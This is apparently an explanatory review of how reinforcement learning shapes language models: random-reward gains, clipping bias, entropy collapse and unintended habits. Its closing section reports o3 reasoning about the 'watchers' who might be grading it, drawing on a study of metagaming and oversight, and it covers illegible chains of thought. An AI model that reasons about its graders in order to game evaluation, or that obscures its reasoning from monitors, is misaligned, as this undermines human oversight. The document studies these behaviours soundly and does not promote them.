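In *Spurious Rewards* (2025, revised February 2026), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for mathematics. The model wrote 16 rollouts per prompt, and each received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

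Training on random rewards also changed the model's style. The share of answers containing Python code, which the model couldn't run, rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and those without it 28.0 percent. The code seems to help, since accuracy rose 15 points without any training when Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." But it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a rise to 95 percent code would have added only about 10 points if both kinds of answer had kept their old accuracy.

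Random rewards often failed to help models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families. Some of these models never wrote code. One OLMo2 model wrote code 98 percent of the time, but it answered correctly only 21 percent of the time with code, compared with 40 percent without it.

### How clipping favors common behaviors

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in code to clipping. GRPO collects a batch of rollouts and often makes several updates from it, eight in their experiments. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. For each token, GRPO computes

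ratio = probability under the updated policy / probability under the policy that wrote the rollout.

It then limits this ratio to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The token contributes the smaller of ratio × A and limited ratio × A to the objective, where A is the advantage. So a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

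Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative advantages contribute to the update, so on average it lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, only positive advantages contribute, so on average the update raises the probability.

The clipping limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02 to exceed the upper limit, which is impossible, while a token at 0.02 only has to rise above 0.024. On average, clipping can therefore only raise the likely token's probability, but it can raise or lower the unlikely token's.

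A case with two actions shows the net effect. Suppose the old policy picks a common action 85 percent of the time and a rare one 15 percent. The rare action reaches its limits at 18 and 12 percent. Let the first update move its logit by 0.3, up or down with equal chance, so that its probability q becomes 19.2 or 11.6 percent. Both values are outside the limits, while the common action stays within its own. The expected change in the rare action's logit at the next update is then

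−αμq(1 − q) after the rise, and +αμq(1 − q) after the fall,

where α is the learning rate and μ is half the average size of the advantage. Since q(1 − q) is 0.155 after the rise and 0.102 after the fall, the downward push is about one and a half times the upward one. Averaged over the two cases, the rare action's logit falls by about 0.027αμ. The upper limit also takes effect sooner. A rise of 0.22 in the logit is enough to reach it, while the lower limit requires a fall of 0.26.

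The effect disappears when two actions are equally likely and reverses when an action's probability is above one half. Clipping therefore works against an accidental habit while it is rare and favors it once it is common. An entropy bonus does the opposite. Clipping has this effect with other rewards too. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes DAPO's developers, who noticed that the upper clipping limit in GRPO, the method DAPO is based on, makes unlikely tokens hard to strengthen.

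### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can't bias the update toward any behavior when the rewards are random. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and each rollout is equally likely to receive any of them, so a rollout's expected advantage is zero regardless of what it contains.

With real rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a behavior more or less common even when its average effect on reward across prompts is zero. Suppose a phrase raises the success rate from 45 to 55 percent on half the prompts and lowers it from 95 to 85 percent on the other half. If the model writes the phrase half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.5 on the first kind of prompt and 0.3 on the second. In large groups, GRPO therefore scales the benefit to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the harm to 0.1/0.3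 = 0.33, so the phrase becomes rarer.

### Four algorithms on the same random rewards

Oertell and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL follow the policy gradient or something close to it. REBEL takes pairs of answers and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. With both algorithms, accuracy rose under true rewards but stayed flat under random ones. PPO and GRPO, which clip their updates, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it on one seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and lowered it on another.

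They then tested a two-armed bandit whose arms had the same average reward. GRPO came to favor whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. This agrees with the calculation above, and because the experiment had no language model, test problems or prompts, none of these can explain the result.

The bandit result is evidence of bias, meaning a shift in the average over seeds. The language-model result mainly shows spread between seeds, since one rise and one fall is what we would expect from random drift. Bias and drift can also combine. If drift moves a habit from 45 to 55 percent in one run and from 55 to 45 in another, clipping will then tend to push the two runs further apart. Measuring how much of the change is a shift in the average requires many runs from the same starting model.

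### Training with and without clipping

Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. One was to remove it from the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts produced only one update. Across several seeds, runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful gain on average. Results were very erratic when clipping was removed from the code, and some of those runs reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with altered batch sizes were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change.

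In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same model with similar settings and got a nearly opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping can't provide a useful learning signal.

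The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because comparing sizes doesn't rule out a lasting effect. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has a mean of zero, so its total over n updates grows only as √n, while the total of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow as n. Even at one seventeenth of the size, such a correction would match the unclipped part's total after about 17², or roughly 290, updates. The actual correction may be smaller than that or change direction.

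The two groups disagree about accuracy, but both found that the policy became more concentrated with clipping and not without it. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed about constant without it. Chen and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell with clipping and rose without it. Both results fit a bias toward common behaviors, which would improve accuracy only if those behaviors are good ones.

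Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models gain more from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck. Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts are correct. Rewarding correctness would give the correct ones a combined advantage of 14 × (1 − 14/16) = 1.75, before any division by the standard deviation. By their formula, random rewards reduce this advantage by 1.75 on average, leaving zero. The formula gives zero for any number of correct answers. It can explain why strong models train more smoothly, because the noise is smaller when nearly all answers are correct, but not why their average accuracy should rise.

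### Memorized problems and low starting scores

Several researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to the test data. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The model had probably seen many of them before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems and found steady gains from accurate rewards but not from random ones. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, but such gains largely vanished on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models.

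*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network and argues that training on random rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the tests are meant to show.

Contamination could explain why recalling an answer raises the score, but not why the model starts to recall more often, since random rewards don't favor recall over reasoning. Clipping, noise or something else would still have to make recall more common. *Checking the Checkers* treats contamination and clipping as competing explanations and calls the question open, but both could be partly right.

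Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this paper and several similar ones compared their trained models with starting scores that were too low. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short research note, estimates that in a fairer comparison random rewards would add about 5 points and true rewards about 15. An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports the criticism: the untrained model scored 49.4 percent with its default prompt but 68.8 percent when they added a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin. Much of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from habits that a different prompt could also have changed.

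*Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that such effects don't require contamination and depend on whether the model is already good at the task. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen-Math family. One Llama-based model trained without clipping improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but its training became unstable soon afterwards.

### Experiments with more seeds

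Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran enough seeds to compare the average change with the spread across them. They took checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2 7B's original training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic problems, using 500 updates per run and random rewards in groups of four. Clipping rarely applied because each group produced only one update. Token ratios left the allowed range in about 0.24 percent of steps in the main experiments and never in an earlier set of 55 runs.

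Accuracy still changed a great deal. One version started at 13.5 percent and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so the average final accuracy of the other four must have been within about six points of the starting accuracy. The 26.8-point average gain was the largest among twelve versions from the same stage of training, and the worst version lost an average of 11.8 points.

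In another experiment, Mao and colleagues fixed the rollouts and their random rewards in advance and trained two versions of the model on them, with 16 runs for each combination. The earlier version came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more task-focused data. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages and best scores.

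| Rollouts written by | Version trained | Average gain (points) | Best run's gain | Average gain of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 0.6 | 7.0 | about 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 4.5 | 66.5 | about 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.9 | 11.5 | about 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.7 | 43.5 | about 11.7 |

In the second row, one run accounts for nearly the whole average gain. Someone who tried only a few seeds would probably have concluded that nothing happened, or might have included that run and reported a huge effect. In the last row, the gain doesn't depend on a single run.

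Average accuracy can rise even if the update is unbiased. A model that starts at 13.5 percent accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. Suppose a useful habit occurs 10 percent of the time and noise moves its logit up or down by 2 with equal probability. Its frequency becomes 45 percent or 1.5 percent, so the average rises from 10 to about 23 percent even though the average logit hasn't changed. Mao and colleagues derive the general form of this effect, which depends on the amount of noise and on how sharply the behavior's frequency curves as the weights change. The effect can also lower the average, as it would if the useful habit were already common.

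However, their training may have had another source of bias. It included a small term that lowered the probability of every sampled token, and the sampling method never chose the least likely tokens. Together these could shift probability toward tokens that the model never sampled in training. The results show that large gains don't require clipping, but noise alone may not have produced them.

The noise also depended on the prompts. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and trained a version that started at 20.5 percent, with 32 runs per condition. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best run ended at 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random, every measurement stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction may have been enough to make the model write something like a worked solution, which training could then strengthen.

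Memorized answers probably don't fully explain these gains, because the test problems were new. The later versions had seen similar problems, though, so they may well have learned the method beforehand. The results also don't necessarily conflict with those of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which looked for steady improvement, because random rewards may produce large gains in only some runs and from only some starting models.

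*Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a routine check on new training methods, but this check needs many seeds. In the eight runs with the largest average gain, results had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, so the average has a standard error of about 11. With the same spread, detecting a 5-point bias at two standard errors would take about 140 runs.

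## Whether the agent keeps testing the alternative

An unbiased update can correct a bad habit only if the agent sometimes acts without it. If the agent uses a phrase with probability p and the phrase lowers the average reward by c, the expected change in the phrase's logit is −αc·p(1 − p), where α is the learning rate. This change shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. Training initially lowers the logit about 250 times more slowly when the phrase appears 99.9 percent of the time than when it appears half the time.

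### How long an established habit lasts

Let n be the number of updates. On the average path, dx/dn = −αc·p(1 − p), and since 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, this equation has an exact solution. A phrase that starts at frequency p falls to 50 percent after

n = [1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))]/(αc)

updates. The table uses α = 0.1 and c = 0.01. Its last column gives the chance that a group of 16 rollouts includes at least one without the phrase.

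| Starting frequency | Updates to fall to 50 percent | Chance of an omission among 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | about 13,300 | 81 percent |
| 99 percent | about 108,000 | 15 percent |
| 99.9 percent | about 1 million | 1.6 percent |

When p is close to 1, the term 1/(1 − p) dominates, so making omissions ten times rarer makes the habit last about ten times as long. In the last row, nearly nine tenths of the million updates pass while the phrase's probability falls from 99.9 to 99 percent. With a penalty this small, noise is about as strong as the average effect of the updates, so a single run could lose the habit much sooner or much later.

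Almost all of the correction comes from the rare attempts without the phrase. Suppose the phrase appears with probability p and lowers the average reward by c. With the model's average reward as the baseline, attempts with the phrase have an average advantage of −(1 − p)c, and attempts without it have +pc. Multiplying each advantage by the attempt's frequency and by (a − p), where a is 1 with the phrase and 0 without it, shows that attempts without the phrase supply a share p of the expected change. If the phrase appears in 99.9 percent of attempts, the one in a thousand without it supplies 99.9 percent of the correction. Under GRPO, a group of 16 rollouts that all open with the phrase contributes nothing to the correction.

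Yu, Li and Wu (2026) report an extreme case in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt, using an algorithm meant to keep the policy varied. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The model had begun to write until it reached the length limit, and the share of responses with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. The model lost almost all its reward this way, but because nearly every rollout failed, most groups of eight had no differences in reward for it to learn from. This was a single run, and the cause of the rambling can't be determined from the log.

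### Committing too early

A faster algorithm may not solve the problem, although it would speed up the average path. Under the natural policy gradient, the expected change is −αc at every frequency, so on that path a habit at 99.9 percent would fall to 50 percent in about 6,900 updates instead of a million.

But dividing each step by p(1 − p) also makes the rare updates much larger. Suppose the model succeeds about half the time, with b = 0.5 and α = 0.1. One attempt without the phrase moves x by about 50, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary rule. If that attempt succeeds, x falls from 6.9 to about −43, and the model will almost never use the phrase. If it fails, x rises to about 57, and the model will omit the phrase less than once in 10²⁴ attempts.

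Chung and colleagues call an update "committal" if it makes the agent likely to repeat whatever it has just done. In their two-action example with a baseline of −1 and a step size of α = 0.1, an agent that starts with a 12 percent chance of choosing the better action has at least a 23 percent chance of never trying it.

Chung and colleagues also separated the effect of commitment from that of noise. Two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline give updates with the same variance. The researchers tried such a pair on three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, with starting probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some of the 15 with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7. The researchers also proved that, for this problem, an agent using the minimum-variance baseline can permanently fail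 to reach the best action, while one using a noisier baseline set between the two best rewards is certain to reach it. That noisier baseline makes the best action more likely and every other action less likely, but setting it requires knowing the rewards in advance.

The same thing happened in a small simulated four-room building. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent earned more and its policy stayed more varied, though it never fully settled on the best route.

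Mei and colleagues turned the idea of commitment into a number in their 2021 paper. Imagine that the agent happens to choose action a every time, and let πₜ(a) be its probability after t updates. The committal rate is

κ(a) = the supremum of all k ≥ 0 for which tᵏ·(1 − πₜ(a)) stays bounded as t grows.

At a rate of 1, the agent's chance of trying anything else shrinks like 1/t, and at a rate of 2, like 1/t². This difference determines whether the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If its chances of doing so on successive attempts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that it hasn't after n attempts is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that it never does is one half.

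Mei and colleagues proved that if the rate is above 1 for any worse action, the agent isn't certain to reach the best one. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, while the natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate. A low rate doesn't guarantee reaching the best action, since an agent that never changes its policy has a rate of 0. The proofs assume rewards without noise. They also imply that an algorithm that commits to good and bad actions equally fast can't both be certain of reaching the best action and approach it faster than 1/t.

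One practical answer is to run a fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run fails 22 percent of the time, as in the worst of Chung and colleagues' simulations, five independent runs all fail only about once in 2,000 tries. This works for habits that lower reward but not for reward-neutral ones, because runs with a reward-neutral habit score as well as runs without it.

Another remedy is to use the policy's current average reward as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that this lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. Once the agent nearly always takes one action, the average reward nearly equals that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and repeating it changes little. With noisy rewards, the guarantee also requires a learning rate that shrinks in a particular way.

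Even when an agent is guaranteed to abandon an inferior action eventually, the switch can take too long to matter. In one simulation from the same paper, the best of 20 actions was worth 0.97 and the second best 0.95, and the agent initially chose the second best 88 percent of the time. It kept favoring that action for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best one.

### The hot stove effect

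Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate how much each option is worth and usually choose the one with the highest estimate. After trying an option, the program updates its estimate Q by a rule such as

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q).

Each later visit to the option removes a tenth of the remaining error that an accident added to its estimated reward, so about 10 percent (0.9²²) is left after 22 visits. The error washes out within a single run because the estimate has a target, the option's true average reward, while the logit of a neutral phrase has none.

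An agent's estimate of an option's value changes only when the agent tries that option. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the agent keeps choosing the option and soon corrects the mistake, but if bad luck makes it too low, the agent avoids the option and the mistake remains. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

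Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 half the time, and the agent always picks the one with the higher estimate. It leaves an option only when that option's estimate falls below the other's, so each estimate it leaves behind is lower than the last. The lower the abandoned estimate, the more bad luck the agent needs before it switches back. If the current option's estimate is 0.5 and the abandoned one's is 0.1, the fastest possible switch back takes 16 failures in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. The agent can thus develop a strong preference between two equal options, even though old rewards soon stop having much effect on its estimates.

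Deliberate exploration weakens this effect. If the agent chooses at random on 5 percent of attempts, it tries the neglected option about once in 40 attempts, so the 22 visits take around 880. Chung and colleagues proved a similar result for the natural gradient, which converges to the best action under any bounded baseline if the updates are suitably reweighted and the least likely action's sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. Mei and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee every action a fixed minimum probability when there are very many actions, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

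### When a habit creates its own cue

Narrow experience can also make an irrelevant feature look informative. *Bad Habits* (Suau et al., 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one example, a colored signal at the start of a maze indicates which of two goals will give a reward. Once the agent takes a fixed route for each color, its position predicts the right goal as well as the signal does, so it can stop using the signal. If something then pushes it off its usual route, it may head for the wrong goal.

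The agent's own policy creates this correlation. Suppose each color appears half the time. An agent that picks the upper or lower route at random learns nothing about the goal from its position. If the agent instead takes the upper route on 99 percent of green trials and 1 percent of purple ones, position predicts the goal 99 percent of the time. Further training on the same routes gives it almost no evidence that the cue is unreliable.

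This also suggests how a neutral habit could start to affect reward. If an agent nearly always does something before a certain kind of step, it may come to rely on having done it, so skipping it would lower reward. The loan-approval model may be a related case, since it followed its rule less often when it had to answer before reasoning.

### Entropy collapse

For language models, researchers measure how much a policy still varies by its entropy. For a yes-or-no choice, entropy is

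H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. For a model's text, the usual figure is the average entropy of its choice at each token. Entropy collapse is a fall in this figure until the model hardly samples alternatives.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus (*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). Entropy fell sharply and then kept declining toward zero. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

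Their explanation starts from a formula for small updates:

change in entropy ≈ −covariance of log-probability and change in logit.

For a single yes-or-no behavior with probability p and logit x, the change in entropy reduces to −x·p(1 − p)·Δx, where Δx is the change in the logit. Raising the logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 if the behavior occurs 90 percent of the time, and raises it by the same amount if it occurs 10 percent of the time. Entropy therefore falls when training favors what the model already tends to do. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was large early in training and stayed positive, because the model's more confident answers tended to be correct. The covariance was also higher on easier problems.

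They also fitted the curve R = −a·e^H + b to performance R and entropy H, where a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve predicts that performance reaches a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. When fitted to the first 36 steps, it predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. This suggested that a model loses entropy as it gains accuracy, and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

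*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a collapse on a much smaller budget. In the first version of an agent that answered questions by searching for information, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from 4.6 to 1.3 percent. Rollouts on the same prompt became more alike, their rewards differed less, and learning stalled without any obvious sign of failure. Verma later found that low entropy accompanied productive learning in some other runs, and advises interpreting entropy together with accuracy.

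### Corrections to the entropy curve

Cui and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold in every training setup, since others had shown different patterns. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus whose weight rose whenever entropy was below its starting level and fell whenever it was above. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. This shows that the trade of entropy for accuracy is avoidable, and it is consistent with the original curve, which describes training without such a bonus.

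Entropy is also a poor guide to performance. Across Jin and colleagues' tests, its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 in programming to 0.63 in following instructions. Yu and colleagues compared six training algorithms on models of two sizes and found that the algorithms ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61 and 71 percent of MATH-500. They ran each combination of algorithm and model size only once.

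The covariance formula seems to predict the overall direction of entropy change well, but not the size of the change at any one token. Hao and colleagues found that a covariance estimate based on it had a correlation of 0.05 or less with the measured entropy changes of individual tokens in three models. They blame the assumption that entropy is the same across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each point in the text, reached a correlation of about 0.4. Yu and colleagues, who computed the covariance over the full vocabulary, correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 95.5 percent of cases, excluding the failed run.

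In Hao and colleagues' version, rewarding a token lowers entropy when the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that point in the text, and raises entropy when the probability is below that threshold. Penalizing the token has the opposite effect.

### Keeping the policy varied

The most common remedy changes the clipping limits. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 let training suppress rare tokens further and made the collapse worse, while raising it to 0.88 eased the collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

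Entropy was also higher without any clipping than with the usual limits, though it still fell. So clipping speeds up the collapse but isn't its only cause. Reusing each batch for more updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits, as did training on less varied problems.

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that target the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov ignores updates from a small random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the most extreme ones. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, gives average accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B of 45.8 percent with GRPO, 47.2 with a raised clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. But Yu and colleagues' failed run also used Clip-Cov. By the time nearly every rollout failed, Clip-Cov was hardly intervening, so it could do little to restore varied behavior.

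Verma tried several remedies on the search agent. A constant entropy bonus was either too weak to stop the collapse or strong enough to make the text incoherent, and no setting worked for a whole run. Raising the clipping limit only delayed the collapse. With Clip-Cov and the raised limit together, entropy swung before settling near 0.73 and later near 0.64 by step 750, more than three times the first version's starting level. Verma concludes that a fixed bonus can't adapt to a pressure that changes during training. Jin and colleagues' adjustable bonus avoids this problem, but it pulls every choice toward an even split, whether or not that is useful.

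Another approach is to change which rollouts drive the updates. Hao and colleagues found that training only on correct rollouts makes entropy collapse quickly, while training only on incorrect ones keeps it high. Jin and colleagues likewise identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of collapse. The low baselines in Chung and colleagues' simulations created a similar situation by making almost every update positive.

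The resemblance does not fully explain the difference in entropy. On a single prompt, raising the chance of success is the same as lowering the chance of failure, so with very small steps both kinds of training move the policy in the same direction on average. The difference must come from something else, such as the noise of finite samples, repeated updates on one batch, or the different weights the two methods give to easy and hard prompts.

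### Too much entropy

Preventing entropy collapse can instead leave entropy too high. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit. Entropy surged between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and erratic, while accuracy leveled off. Most of the entropy increase came from responses with negative advantages. Lowering the clipping limit made only a small difference at best, and accuracy still leveled off late in training.

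Wu and colleagues therefore changed the baseline from each group's average reward to a quantile of its rewards, which is always 0 or 1 when the rewards are 0 or 1. In one setting, the baseline is 0 if at most 60 percent of the group's answers are correct, so training reinforces the successes and ignores the failures. If more are correct, the baseline is 1, so training penalizes the failures and ignores the successes. With a tuned threshold, about 80 percent of responses had an advantage of zero. Entropy became steadier, and accuracy kept improving past the earlier plateau.

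With this baseline, a phrase that doesn't affect reward still has an expected change of zero. Raising the upper clipping limit weakens clipping's bias toward common behaviors, but neither the baseline nor the higher limit returns a phrase to its old frequency.

### Whether incidental choices become fixed too

A fall in average entropy doesn't show which choices have become fixed. An average of 0.07 could mean that every token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 98.7 and 1.3 percent. It could also mean that one token in ten is still a 50-50 choice and the rest are certain. The 50-50 choices might be the ones that don't affect reward.

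The covariance formula gives some reason to expect this. A neutral phrase's logit is not expected to change, so to a first approximation the entropy of that choice isn't either. Entropy should fall mainly where reward favors an option that is already common. But a neural network's choices share weights, and training may make the model more confident in general. If training doubled every logit, a phrase at 60 percent would rise to 69 percent and one at 90 percent to almost 99, even though neither affected reward.

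Some of Jin and colleagues' measurements suggest that confidence spreads this way. After the model was trained on mathematics alone, its entropy also fell on programming and instruction-following prompts, though less than on mathematics. The model gave higher probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and the gap between the two narrowed. An entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a negative bonus, which rewards certainty, made it worse. Training did not reward wrong answers, so the higher confidence in them looks like a side effect, and neutral wording could be affected the same way.

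Yu and colleagues looked more directly at choices between equally rewarded options. They grouped correct solutions, which all earn the same reward, by mathematical strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, e^H, where H is the entropy of the mixture. Three equally common strategies count as 3, while a mixture of 80, 10 and 10 percent counts as about 1.9. This number fell to some extent in every trained model for which they could report it, so training had narrowed the choice among equally rewarded strategies.

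However, strategies differ somewhat from useless phrases. They compete with wrong methods during training, which tends to widen an early lead, and some may succeed more often than others. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much the wording varied within one strategy, which would bear more directly on incidental habits.

The best evidence on wording comes from Wu and colleagues' high-entropy run, for which they listed the words that appeared where the model was most uncertain. At step 20 these included many varied expressions, such as "wait" and "perhaps." By step 80 the model had begun to rely on a few stock words, such as "so" and "let," even though its entropy had surged. Wording can therefore become more uniform even when average entropy is high. But reward may have favored the change, since "wait" often introduces a check and "so" often introduces a conclusion. We also can't tell from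 a single run whether another would have settled on the same words.

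## What trained language models show

Released language models have developed habits that nobody intended, including strings of nonsense in their reasoning and frequent mentions of goblins. Such a habit is evidence about accidental reinforcement only if it doesn't affect the reward. But the habit may help the model, or the developers may have rewarded it by mistake.

### Unreadable reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave a coherent final answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more readable. Harder questions produced more illegible reasoning, as did larger models trained the same way.

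R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the reasoning in each attempt for illegibility. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4 percent of its attempts scored above 7.

Accuracy fell by 53 percent when the reasoning was cut off at a legibility threshold and the model had to answer from what remained. The study takes this as a sign that the illegible text contributes to the answer. But the cut also removes any later readable reasoning and forces the model to answer from unfinished work, which it never had to do in training. The loan-approval model likewise did worse when it had to answer in an unfamiliar way. A fairer test would delete only the illegible passages and, for comparison, also cut readable reasoning at the same points.

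Much of R1's nonsense may have come from how the model was hosted rather than from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no attempt scored above 5. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 percent. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, the share of wrong answers fell from 78 to 48 percent. Both hosts apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so the first had probably set the model up badly in some other way.

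The study's author found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thinks the garbled text may have helped, since it could be better than no reasoning and worse than readable reasoning. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with correctness overall. Reward-neutral text would be expected to produce roughly this result, but a faulty host could have affected this test too. The results for QwQ may be more reliable, though the author wasn't confident of that either.

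### Words with new meanings

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote odd phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." According to the discussion under the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. Some readers interpreted the repetition as an accidental effect of outcome rewards, of the kind the spandrel argument describes.

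In 2026, a commenter in that discussion who had helped write a study of o3's reasoning suggested a different cause. Samples from before o3's safety training contained much less of this repetition, so the commenter thinks it came largely from that training. The training included supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example texts) on the reasoning itself. If so, these repeated words are poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does. The suggestion is based on comparing two stages of one model, and it doesn't explain why the fine-tuning would increase repetition.

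Even before safety training, o3's reasoning wasn't ordinary English. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked several words through the part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities. The model used "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often as training went on, and increasingly used them to refer to whoever or whatever might be grading it. "Redwood," from the name of a safety research organization, came to mean many things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. In five evaluations, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI."

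Thinking about how a task is graded can raise reward, so this reasoning may have spread because it was useful. The choice of word is more likely to be accidental, since "watchers" presumably works no better than "graders." If the model happened to use one of several equally good words more often early on, that word's lead could have grown while the reasoning was still spreading.

### Gibberish that sometimes succeeds

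Meta's report on its Code World Model, *CWM* (2025), describes a case where reinforcement learning seems to have made gibberish more common. Gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in training, but it can increase later, when training reinforces some successful rollouts that contain it. This happened especially in software-engineering tasks, where a rollout could include up to 128 rounds of tool use.

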